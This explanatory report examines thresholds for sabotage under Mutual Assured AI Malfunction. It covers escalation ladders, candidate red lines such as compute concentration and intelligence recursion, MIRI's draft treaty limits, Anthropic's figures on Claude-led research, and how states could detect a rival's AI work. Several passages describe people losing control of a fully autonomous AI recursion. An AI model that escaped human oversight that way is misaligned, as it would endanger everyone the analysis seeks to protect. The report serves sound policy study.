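# Warning thresholds for sabotage and preventive action in AI deterrence proposals

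## What AI deterrence proposals threaten and why they need a trigger

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal for keeping peace between states that compete in artificial intelligence. It assumes that rivals will sabotage any project through which a state seeks dominance in AI-driven power, and that expecting sabotage will deter states from trying. Dan Hendrycks, director of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety, proposed it in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The name echoes Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other would survive to strike back.

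The three authors fear a race for superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If a state waits until a rival has superintelligence, the rival may be too strong to stop, but acting at the first sign of progress would mean attacking ordinary commercial research. The development that would justify sabotage lies somewhere between these two points, and much of the later argument about MAIM is over whether anyone can define it and detect it in time.

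### The case for expecting sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that states have a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence even if they don't know whether the rival could control it. If the rival keeps control, it may gain weapons and defenses that nobody can match, perhaps enough to disable other states' nuclear forces. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone.

States also have the means to sabotage a rival's AI project. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics published six months later, lists the weak points of frontier projects. These projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in datacenters too large and too hot to bury easily. Most laboratories guard their secrets poorly, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

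Hendrycks and colleagues argue that because rivals have both the motive and the means to attack, a state seeking an AI monopoly "must assume competitors will maim their project before it nears completion". The term maiming attack covers everything from covert sabotage to a missile strike. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* suggests that the threat of an attack could be enough for deterrence to work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that each side in a race tries to slow the other in order to pull ahead, while under mutual deterrence each side also slows itself.

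One objection is that a state might never get far enough ahead to dominate the others. Wildeford and Delaney (2025), in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, observed that China was then only about six months behind the United States, that it could probably steal American models, and that nuclear forces might survive whatever an early superintelligence could do to them. Hendrycks and Khoja respond by pointing to the intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which many AI systems design the next generation. If research runs at machine speed, a lead of a few months could become a very large gap in capability.

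Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, later estimated probabilities for this chain, assuming an American lead. Delaney gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment. Given that, Delaney gives a 60% chance that China would mount attacks that set American AI back by at least six months, and then a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. The chance of all three is about 25%. These are one analyst's judgments, but they illustrate how a conclusion can be unlikely even when each step towards it is more likely than not.

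Readers have also disagreed about whether MAIM is a forecast or a policy. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they describe a dynamic and do not advocate attacks, yet they recommend steps to stabilize it. Wildeford and Delaney complained that the paper blurred forecast and advice, and a defender of MAIM granted in a comment on their essay that it could have been clearer. As a forecast, MAIM requires only that some development would in fact provoke an attack, but as a policy it requires a trigger that both sides can recognize beforehand.

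### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange a state's options on a ladder of five rungs. The lowest is espionage, by which a state learns what its rival is building. The second is covert sabotage, which causes damage that the victim might mistake for an ordinary fault. The third is overt cyberattacks, which visibly disrupt a project, and the fourth is kinetic attacks, which use physical force against datacenters. The highest is broader hostilities, in which a state threatens things unrelated to AI.

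David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that now works largely on AI policy, gives two reasons for climbing by stages in *Refining MAIM* (2025). The rival gets a chance to back down, and the attacker, who cannot be sure that mild measures will work, finds out whether harsher ones are necessary. (MIRI published the essay in a series whose pieces speak only for their named authors, so its verdicts are Abecassis's own.)

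An escalation ladder also implies more than one trigger, because evidence that justifies a low rung may fall far short of justifying a high one. States spy on each other's technology in calm times without any special reason, but a missile strike on a datacenter would need a very good reason.

Cyberattacks and covert sabotage might not remain effective, because states and companies can harden AI projects by making their facilities, software or supply chains more difficult to attack or spy on. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became very resistant to both, deterrence would rest on the threat of missiles alone, which it describes as dangerously unstable.

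Moving up the ladder changes the kind of deterrence as well as its severity. Deterrence by denial threatens to make the unwanted act fail, as when a country arms an ally so that an invasion would not succeed. Deterrence by punishment threatens further harm, such as economic sanctions after an invasion. Disabling an AI project is denial, while attacking a rival's other assets because it would not stop the project is punishment. Abecassis thinks the top rung moves from denial to punishment. Strategists often regard credible denial as more reliable than punishment, though it deters only if failure looks close to certain.

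### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Mutual assured destruction (MAD) threatens retaliation for an attack that has already begun. A missile launch is a discrete event that sensors detect within minutes, and the retaliation targets the country that fired. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state would act against an AI program still under way, before anyone has suffered harm, based on a judgment about where the program is heading.

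A formal model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes the contrast exact. Suppose a nuclear first strike costs I to mount and succeeds with probability π, winning a prize worth V. If it fails, the attacker suffers destruction D. The expected payoff of striking is πV − (1 − π)D − I, while waiting preserves the status quo and is worth about zero. The attacker is therefore indifferent when the prize equals

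V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

and strikes only for something larger. With I at 10 and D at 100, an even chance of success gives a V* of 120. Cut the chance to one in a hundred, as a secure retaliatory force would, and V* rises to 10,900. Hardly any prize is worth that, so both sides wait.

In the model of the race for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches humans across the board, the second strike has no counterpart. A leader that keeps its AGI under control dominates the follower completely, so the follower has nothing left to retaliate with. If the leader fails to control it, the follower shares the ruin, so waiting is no longer safe. One can read MAIM as an attempt to restore the missing risk at an earlier stage, by making the racing state less likely ever to gain that dominance.

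Wildeford and Delaney argue more informally. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work and check whether MAIM has them. They find that it lacks a clear red line, a clear view of the danger as it approaches, certainty about who is responsible for an attack, and a shared understanding of the rules. They think it doubtful, but possible, that the means of retaliation would survive a first strike, that retaliation would succeed, and that the technology would stay under its owner's control.

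Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging a preemptive scheme by the standards of a retaliatory one. Sabotage does not have to follow an attack, so no arsenal has to survive one, and a state can fear sabotage even if it could not prove who was responsible. They also argue that MAIM has to hold only for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. The reply answers the criticisms about retaliation fairly well, but it does little to address the missing red line and the poor visibility. If anything, these problems are more serious for MAIM, because it depends on a judgment made before the attack. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* summarizes the argument in three steps, one of which is that the major powers closely track their rivals' AI development. Without that tracking, a state has no reason to act at one moment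 rather than another.

### Threshold, red line, indicator

In this report, the watching state monitors a rival's AI program and may intervene, and the watched state is that rival. The threshold is the development at which the watching state would intervene, whether or not it has said so. Once it tells the watched state what the threshold is, precisely or vaguely, the threshold is also a red line. An indicator is an observable sign that helps the watching state judge whether the watched state has crossed the threshold or soon will.

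Suppose a government has privately set a threshold for action: it will act when AI systems take over all of the research at a rival's leading laboratory. A jump in the laboratory's electricity use, or a report that it has stopped hiring scientists, would be an indicator, but either might have an innocent explanation. The government could raise a false alarm by concluding that the rival has crossed the threshold when it has not, or it could miss a real crossing. Nuclear deterrence largely avoids this difficulty because the threshold is a launch, which can be observed almost directly, although early-warning systems have reported launches that never happened.

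The timing of the threshold determines whether sabotage would be preemptive, a response to an attack thought to be imminent, or preventive, a response to a danger expected later. In writing on MAIM, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter refers to preventive sabotage, while Hendrycks and Khoja refer to preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear program. By the ordinary definitions, most sabotage under MAIM would be preventive, because an unfinished AI project is not an attack and its owner may never intend one.

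Hendrycks and Khoja dispute that conclusion. They argue that states could regard a bid for total dominance as an act of war, which would make sabotage self-defense. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organization, had called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive. The two sides disagree partly about where the threshold lies. A threshold closer to a working superintelligence makes the word "preemptive" more accurate, but it leaves less room for the warning–response gap, which is the time and political hesitation between the first warning and an effective response.

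### Related proposals

The idea of backing a limit on AI with force predates MAIM. In the TIME magazine article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* (2023), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, called for a worldwide ceiling on compute, the chips and processing power used to train and run AI systems. The ceiling would fall as training methods grew more efficient, with no exception for governments or armies. States would track all sales of graphics processors, the chips on which AI runs. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of them, the others should be willing to destroy it by airstrike.

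The trigger in that scheme is a building full of chips, which is physical and appears fairly early in AI development. An international agreement would also make the rule public in advance. Hendrycks and colleagues do not require a treaty at the outset and would allow AI development to go much further, so their threshold is harder to identify.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a MIRI research agenda, treats MAIM as one version of a wider scenario it calls "Threat of Sabotage", in which states keep AI at a low level everywhere by threatening to interfere with one another's projects. The scenario's stability depends on how well states can see into those projects, how well they can sabotage them, and breakout time (how long a state would need to advance secretly past the permitted level). Detection and response together must take less time than breakout.

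Barnett and Scher add that projects must be secure enough to keep terrorists and other private groups from stealing dangerous models, yet insecure enough for rival governments to observe and interfere with them. They rate the scenario's risk of war as high and its risk of lost control as moderate, and they would prefer that states build the means for a coordinated halt.

### Seven conditions for a working threat

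Abecassis's essay draws on general deterrence theory for a checklist that applies to the whole family. For deterrence to succeed:

1. The rival has no way to take the unwanted action without crossing the red line.
2. The deterring state can monitor the red line.
3. It can communicate the red line clearly.
4. Its ability to carry out the threat is credible.
5. Its will to do so is credible.
6. The threatened cost outweighs what the rival stands to gain.
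7. The rival is sufficiently responsive to costs and benefits.

Conditions 4 to 7 concern the threat and the state receiving it, and Abecassis doubts that MAIM meets them. Developers can restart a sabotaged training run from a saved copy. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them. A delay seems a weak deterrent to a state that believes its survival is at stake, and a stronger deterrent would mean moving from denial to punishment.

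Rehman and colleagues also argue that a state has little reason to halt its own program under threat, since it would lose roughly as much by halting as it would through sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is useful even against a rival determined to race, because it can steer the rival toward less dangerous methods and forces it to divert resources from research to hardening. They add that a rival that hardens and refuses to negotiate has revealed its intentions. This defends MAIM as a way to slow and manage a race, which is a more modest aim than preventing one.

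Conditions 1 to 3 all concern the red line. Abecassis's example of ordinary deterrence, American efforts to dissuade China from invading Taiwan, easily meets them. The implicit line is the start of a large-scale attack. China would have to cross it to invade, other countries would see it happen, and everyone knows roughly what counts as an invasion, even though Washington keeps its response ambiguous.

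AI deterrence is meant to prevent a rival's dominance, so the line has to fall at some earlier step in a research program. If the rival can reach superintelligence without taking that step, the watching state is monitoring the wrong thing. If outsiders cannot see the step, sabotage may strike a state that never took it, and a state that expects sabotage either way gains nothing by holding back. If the two governments understand the line differently, one may cross it while believing it has not. Abecassis considers the lack of effective, monitorable and clear red lines the major flaw in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research would serve as a line, and that deterrence does not need a precise one.

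## Which developments could serve as the threshold

A rival could treat fully automated AI research as the threshold for intervening, or it could choose an earlier or later development. Before a state can automate its research, it must obtain advanced chips, gather them in datacenters and train a capable enough model on them. If the automated research succeeds, it may produce weapons that change the military balance.

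The table lists six candidate thresholds in order. The times are rough judgments that assume a state moves from one step to the next as fast as it can.

| Candidate | What the watched state is doing | What would count as crossing | Time left to act | Harmless activity it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced chip production | Building or running AI chip factories | Opening a plant, or exceeding an agreed output | Years, perhaps a decade for a state starting from nothing | Much of the advanced chip industry |
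| Concentration of compute | Gathering chips in large datacenters | A cluster above a set capacity | Months to years | Cloud computing, science, everyday use of AI |
| Large training run | Training a new general-purpose model | A run above a set number of operations | Probably months | Most commercial model development |
| Dangerous capability | Testing a model that can, for example, mount advanced cyberattacks | A test score above a set level | Uncertain, since the owner can use a finished model at once | Models for programming, security and medicine |
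| Intelligence recursion | Running thousands of AIs that design their successors | Research that continues without people | Disputed, from days to years | Little, if the line really means full autonomy |
| Fielded AI-enabled weapon | Deploying a weapon that AI research made possible | Deployment | Little or none | Almost none |

### From chip factories to weapons

Chip production is the easiest of these to watch, because so few companies can do it. Nvidia designs most AI chips and TSMC manufactures them on machines that only ASML makes, as MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its draft treaty on superintelligence points out. The full draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), suggests that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the industry behind them, a country might take a decade or more to rebuild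 what it needed. It also estimates that the main hardware companies employ around a million people, while the top AI companies have only about 5,000 researchers. A threshold at chip production would therefore affect a very large industry because of what a few thousand people might do with its chips.

A large cluster of chips is closer to the danger, but it shows only what a state could do, because the chips that train a new model can also run existing ones for customers. The United States and China already have large clusters, so a threat could no longer deter them from building any. A state would have to make its rival dismantle or cap the clusters it has, which is usually harder than deterring construction.

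A training run produces a new model. Researchers usually measure the run's size in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. The count is an imperfect guide to the model's ability, because better algorithms produce more capable models with the same amount of computation.

Developers have recently discussed another measure, pretraining loss, which shows how well a language model compresses text after the first stage of training. It should therefore reflect better algorithms as well as more compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. They would not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behavior had reached a set milestone. Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, welcomed the proposal but saw drawbacks. Kaplan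 (2026) noted in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, so a model could become a much better researcher while staying within a loss limit.

A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would avoid these indirect measures. Abecassis takes highly sophisticated cyberattacks, expert-level virology and fully autonomous AI research as examples from the appendix to *Superintelligence Strategy*. But someone has to decide what score crosses the threshold. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that some AI systems without bioweapons safeguards already exceeded expert level on numerous virology benchmarks, yet no government publicly treated this as grounds for sabotage.

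Abecassis adds that capabilities tend to advance together. A model that programs better will probably also be better at AI research, even if its developers didn't intend that. Developers cannot reliably predict how good their next model will be at finding software vulnerabilities, for instance, and they can extend its abilities after training with new techniques and tools. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt voluntary pauses that begin when a model shows a hazardous capability, partly because militaries want those capabilities, so a worrying test result may encourage the watched state to continue.

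A fielded weapon leaves much less doubt about the danger. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure, which would give its owner great power without cancelling nuclear deterrence. They also imagine sensors that could cancel nuclear deterrence by revealing the position of nuclear submarines. Once such a weapon or sensor is in use, sabotaging the AI project might achieve nothing, because the technology might no longer depend on the project.

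Early thresholds rely on physical signs that outsiders can find, but they also cover much ordinary industry. Late thresholds are more specific to the danger but leave little margin for error. This trade-off has exceptions, since a weapons test might be easier to detect than a recursion running inside an ordinary datacenter. A state monitoring its rival might respond to a huge new datacenter with more spying and reserve sabotage for a recursion, but it would still have to decide which development justifies doing damage.

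### The case for the recursion threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate how far an intelligence recursion could speed up research by imagining 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Together, the copies would supply the labor of a million researchers. Much of that labor might be wasted, for instance while experiments wait for chips. But even if research as a whole went only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

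The strongest argument for setting the threshold at a recursion is that it closely matches the danger rivals fear, which is a sudden and overwhelming lead. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a recursion the most plausible way to get such a lead, and they note that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that a temporary lead could become durable because AI systems can help make smarter ones.

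A recursion is dangerous even if its owner has no hostile intentions. Hendrycks and colleagues think people who started one at full speed would most likely lose control of it, even with the best existing safeguards. A watching state would not have to prove that its rival wanted to dominate anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja expect even the rival's allies would be gravely concerned.

The threshold also restricts the watched state relatively little, since the state could keep its chip factories, its commercial models and its human researchers with their AI assistants. A government has more reason to respect a threshold that lets it keep its AI industry. Hendrycks and Khoja reject "AGI" as a threshold because the term has too little meaning to shape a rival's expectations. Research that continues without people can at least be described. In a post that Abecassis quotes, Hendrycks gives the example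 of thousands of AIs doing fully automated research. He expects that a recursion would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

Even if they would have months, which is disputed, the word "fully" makes the threshold problematic. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, objected that the company had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. If so, a rival waiting for full automation could miss much of the acceleration it feared. The watched state could also keep a few people in the process to approve what the AIs had already decided, and deny that its research was fully autonomous.

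Hendrycks and Khoja partly allow for this. They write that if a recursion turns out to be too close to superintelligence, the transparency measures they recommend could help states commit to earlier lines with wider safety margins. This brings them closer to Abecassis's position, though they treat earlier lines only as a fallback.

### The case for earlier thresholds

Abecassis considers the point when AIs capable of a recursion are already at work the latest possible time to respond. Very little would then separate acceptable from unacceptable use. A state might use its AIs to write ordinary software, then turn them to building a cyberweapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal. Abecassis would therefore set the threshold at advanced chip fabrication or at the concentration of compute that frontier AI requires. Deterrence would then aim to prevent advanced AI development altogether instead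 of policing its last stage, and Abecassis accepts that this would delay some of the benefits.

Scher and colleagues want a limit on training well below any plausible danger point, because nobody can reliably predict how much training produces a dangerous system. They also want to stop training before such a system exists. Preventing a training run means controlling large groups of chips, but once a dangerous model exists, governments would also have to control how people run it, which would require much more intrusive monitoring. Delay also makes control harder because AI chips spread and states may build secret facilities.

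The case for an early threshold depends on how large one thinks the danger is. Scher and colleagues believe that the current course could end in human extinction, and regard even a 10% chance of that as unacceptable. A government that thought the chance much smaller would find it hard to justify attacking a datacenter whose owner had only exceeded a size limit. Early thresholds make most sense to people who want to stop the development of superintelligence everywhere, including in their own country. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep competing in AI while deterring the most dangerous projects, and an early threshold would cover too many projects for that purpose.

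### The limits in MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues turn the early-threshold argument into treaty text. Their draft, published in November 2025, would create a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher and colleagues kept the main limits in the version they presented at a 2026 conference, and MIRI gives the same figures in its summary of May 2026:

- **Above 10²² FLOP:** a developer must report a training run in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it.
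- **Above 10²³ FLOP:** no further training of an existing model.
- **Above 10²⁴ FLOP:** no training at all, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine or self-driving vehicles.
- **Above 16 H100-equivalents:** owners must move the chips into monitored facilities. (The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip, and 16 of them cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.)

These limits are low by present standards. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times the level of the ban. MIRI cites an estimate that developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues call their figures best guesses and expect negotiators to revise them.

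The draft's chip limit would make a forbidden training run on a small unmonitored cluster very slow. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second. Running continuously at half that rate, they would need about four years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP limit for new models, but only about five months to reach the 10²³ FLOP limit for existing ones. A hidden cluster of legal size would therefore be more useful for improving an existing model than for training a new one.

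Better algorithms would also weaken a fixed limit. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years would match one of 10²⁵ FLOP today. Advances can also be sudden. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the necessary computation about sevenfold. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, and lets the director of the coalition's technical body change the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, when waiting would pose a security risk.

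Under Article II, the parties base enforcement on the presumption that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorization is trying to build superintelligence. A state monitoring compliance would not need to show what the new model could do or what its developers intended. This avoids much of the argument over capabilities, but it also means treating every large unauthorized run as an attempt to build superintelligence.

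Article XII allows "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is violating the agreement to develop superintelligence, or is about to. The target need not have signed the agreement. Permitted actions include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and except in urgent cases a state must first try other means, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons, identify its targets and state the conditions under which it will stop. The other parties agree not to retaliate against actions that meet these requirements.

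Deciding whether a party has violated the agreement is harder. A party accused of a violation has five days to explain itself, after which the accuser can take the dispute to the Executive Council. The council's only initial members are the United States and China, and it acts by consensus, so either could block a finding against itself. Article XII requires a review after an attack but not the council's approval beforehand. An attacker with a seat on the council could also block an unfavorable verdict in that review. The draft gives the two countries a shared threshold, but in a serious dispute each would still have to judge for itself whether the other had crossed it.

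### Salami slicing

A clear threshold can also fail if the watched state crosses it in steps too small to justify a response, a tactic called salami slicing. Suppose that intervening would do the watching state 10 units of harm, and that each advance by its rival adds 1 unit of danger. No single advance justifies intervening, but after eleven advances the total danger exceeds the harm from intervening. The watching state can avoid this by judging the total danger instead of the latest step, but then it has to decide beforehand how much danger it will tolerate.

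Abecassis compares the problem to Ukraine and Taiwan, where an aggressor can make gains without quite crossing a red line. AI companies need not be trying to deceive anyone when they take similar steps, since they give their models more research work to save time. Abecassis expects the resulting speedup to increase smoothly, so a rival could watch the whole process and find no moment when assisted research became automated research.

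### Testing the threshold on Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, provides an unusually direct measure of this process. It covers the share of the company's AI research and development that AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February.

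*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic measured AI's role in its model development. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into categories. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the work on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the level just below full autonomy, AI completes most of a task from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. More than 90% of the work involved at least collaboration with AI, but Claude did none of it fully autonomously.

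Read literally, the recursion threshold had not been crossed, because it requires full autonomy and the measured share of fully autonomous work was zero. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* likewise defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor fully autonomously, and says the company has not reached that point. Yet the share of work that Claude led had risen by at least 25 percentage points in six months. A government watching only for full autonomy would have had no reason to respond to this change.

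A threshold at a lower percentage would be somewhat arbitrary. At 1%, almost nobody would think an attack justified. At 26%, people still led about three-quarters of the work. Nothing in particular happens at 50%, when AI begins to lead most tasks, though a round number would have some appeal.

The percentages are hard to interpret because the same increase can speed up research a little or a lot, depending on where it starts. Suppose AI did a share *p* of the work instantly, while people did the rest, one task after another, at their old speed. Research would then go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times the old speed at 26%, twice at 50%, ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. The rise from 1% to 26% would speed up research far less than the rise from 90% to 99%, so a government that waited for a dramatic effect might have few percentage points left before AI did all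 the work.

On this evidence, a rival should not have attacked at any percentage up to 26%. The rise was a good reason to spy more closely and perhaps to ask for an explanation. A rival that had secretly chosen 25% as its threshold would also have had to wait until mid-September for the August figure, which appeared only because Anthropic chose to publish it.

The share of work also doesn't measure how fast the models are improving. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal data and interviews with staff to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (reported in Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). According to a summary by Globaia, METR would not have been surprised if the true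 figure were 1.3 or 3 times, and attributed about 80% of the speedup to AI.

METR's estimate is higher than the 1.35 in the simple calculation. The two measure slightly different things, but the difference is likely partly because AI also speeds up work that people still lead. In this respect, the 26% figure may understate how far AI has changed research.

In other respects, a high share of AI-written code can exaggerate the change. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, has argued that even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, its engineers might be less than twice as productive, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. Faster work also does not speed up progress by the same amount. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that researchers would have to work about five times as fast for overall AI progress to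 double in speed.

The percentage also doesn't show which tasks Claude led. According to Globaia, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Choosing what to do next is a large part of research, and the change there has been more gradual. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal Anthropic experiment in which Claude matched human researchers' judgment about the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. If this kind of judgment is the last obstacle to a recursion, a threshold based on it would be more informative than one based on the share of all tasks.

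Finally, the figure covers one company, and Claude models did the grading. A state monitoring a rival would care about every laboratory in that country and would have little reason to accept ratings from a company's own model. Anthropic expects its numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down. They might also change if a foreign government made 30% or 50% a reason for sabotage, since a company could give more tasks a nominal human leader without changing much about the work. Outside experts with access to a company's internal data can check for this, but their evidence may not reach a rival. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid disclosing information that could help other AI developers, and METR found that much of the redacted evidence had more than one plausible interpretation.

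## What a watching state can and cannot detect

A threshold can deter a rival only if the watching state would notice the rival crossing it. Hendrycks and colleagues are fairly optimistic about this. They expect that spies would need only an undiscovered flaw in the iPhone or in the workplace messaging service Slack to get into most AI companies. They think satellites could easily spot a giant superintelligence project in the American desert, as well as undeclared datacenters elsewhere. They also think governments could track advanced chips through export licenses, inspections and firmware that makes each chip report roughly where it is.

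A state can use satellites and chip records to locate a rival's AI hardware, and espionage to learn how it is being used. MAIM depends on both because the threshold Hendrycks and colleagues favor, an intelligence recursion, is a way of using hardware that a rival may already own. They class the surveillance of rival AI projects as a "wicked" problem, an open-ended one with no purely technical fix, and want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections so that they need not rely on espionage alone.

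### Which evidence could confirm which threshold

The table shows what each means of collection could confirm if it worked well.

| Means of collection | Threshold it could confirm | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power data | A large concentration of compute | What the chips are doing |
| Records of chip production and sales | Chip production above a limit | Where the chips went and who uses them |
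| Human sources | A recursion, a dangerous capability or a secret weapon | Whether the source knows enough and is telling the truth |
| Intercepted communications | A recursion, a large training run or a worrying test result | Whatever the staff did not write down or send |
| Published models and papers | A dangerous capability in a released model | Everything the developer has kept back |

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that satellites can reliably find datacenters that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment stands out. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like that of a hospital or hotel, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single open study, so intelligence agencies may do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a deliberately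 hidden site with 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

AI chips are easier to trace to their owners than to their locations. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. The datacenters Epoch identified from public sources, concentrating on the largest, held only 15% of the chips. A government could probably use such figures to tell whether a rival had enough compute for a dangerous project, but not whether the project had begun.

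Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gives three reasons why knowing exactly where AI chips are would not be enough to assess an AI project (in Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND and Perry World House collection). A company in one country may control a datacenter in another, the same chips can do many kinds of work, and better algorithms let one developer achieve more than another with the same chips. He therefore thinks external signals alone are unlikely to show whether a project is civilian or military, or whether anyone has authorized it.

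Sarah Kreps is more hopeful in the same collection, suggesting that compute tracking, hardware audits and patterns of energy use could verify development activity without intrusive inspection. The two positions are partly compatible, because it is easier to verify that a datacenter is busy than to find out why. For instance, a government that saw a rival stockpiling chips might conclude that the rival was racing for superintelligence when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service.

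Power data can sometimes reveal a little more. A training run alternates about once a second between intense computation and a pause in which the chips exchange results, so the datacenter's power use rises and falls in a rhythm. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a meter that looks for this rhythm. It caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. They have not yet tried it on a real datacenter, and other work with a similar rhythm would also set it off. The meter would have to be on site and beyond the operator's control, which a rival government could rarely arrange without an inspection agreement.

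Even a perfect meter would not confirm a recursion, because it could show that a laboratory was training a model but not whether people or AIs had designed the model and decided to train it. Thousands of AIs doing research in a datacenter might look much like thousands of AI assistants serving customers.

Evidence of that kind has to come from inside the laboratory. An employee might know whether people still choose the experiments, and internal messages might show who approves them. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, lists spies, unintentional leaks and whistleblowers among the human sources that could help detect secret AI development. It also suggests that intelligence agencies, which already intercept communications, could target those of AI developers, datacenters and chip producers.

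Stolen messages could be very informative. A spy inside Anthropic's systems, for instance, could attempt a rougher version of the company's own study of how much research Claude leads. But good access does not guarantee a clear answer. METR had internal data and staff interviews, yet its estimate of Anthropic's speedup still had a wide margin of error, and a foreign agency would usually have less information.

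A recursion might also make these sources less useful. As AIs took over the research, fewer employees would understand it in detail, and people would discuss less of it in messages. The watching state would then need access to the AI systems' logs, which a developer might guard more closely than its office chat.

Published models provide the most direct evidence of capability. If a company releases a model's weights (the numbers learned in training, which a computer needs to run the model), any government can download them and test for dangerous abilities. Leading Chinese companies have increasingly released models this way, which partly offsets the difficulty of spying on them. But these tests cover only the models a developer was willing to publish, and it has usually started on a better one by then.

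### What DeepSeek showed about compute as a guide

In an August 2025 article in AI Frontiers, Jason Ross Arnold set out four observability problems for MAIM: poor proxies for progress, the speed of progress, the dispersal of development, and spying that itself provokes a rival. MAIM relies heavily on chips, datacenters and compute as proxies, and these may not reveal how close a state is to superintelligence. Arnold thinks new algorithms, model architectures and more efficient learning from data could matter just as much. His main example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025.

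DeepSeek reported that R1 outperformed OpenAI's o1 on several benchmarks and that the company had spent far less than American laboratories to develop its models. Its developers gave much of the credit to better algorithms. Nvidia lost $589 billion in market value on January 27 (Mok, *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*). American officials were surprised too. According to The Washington Times (2025), OpenAI had told senior officials, including members of the National Security Council, that it believed it was four to six months ahead of its competitors.

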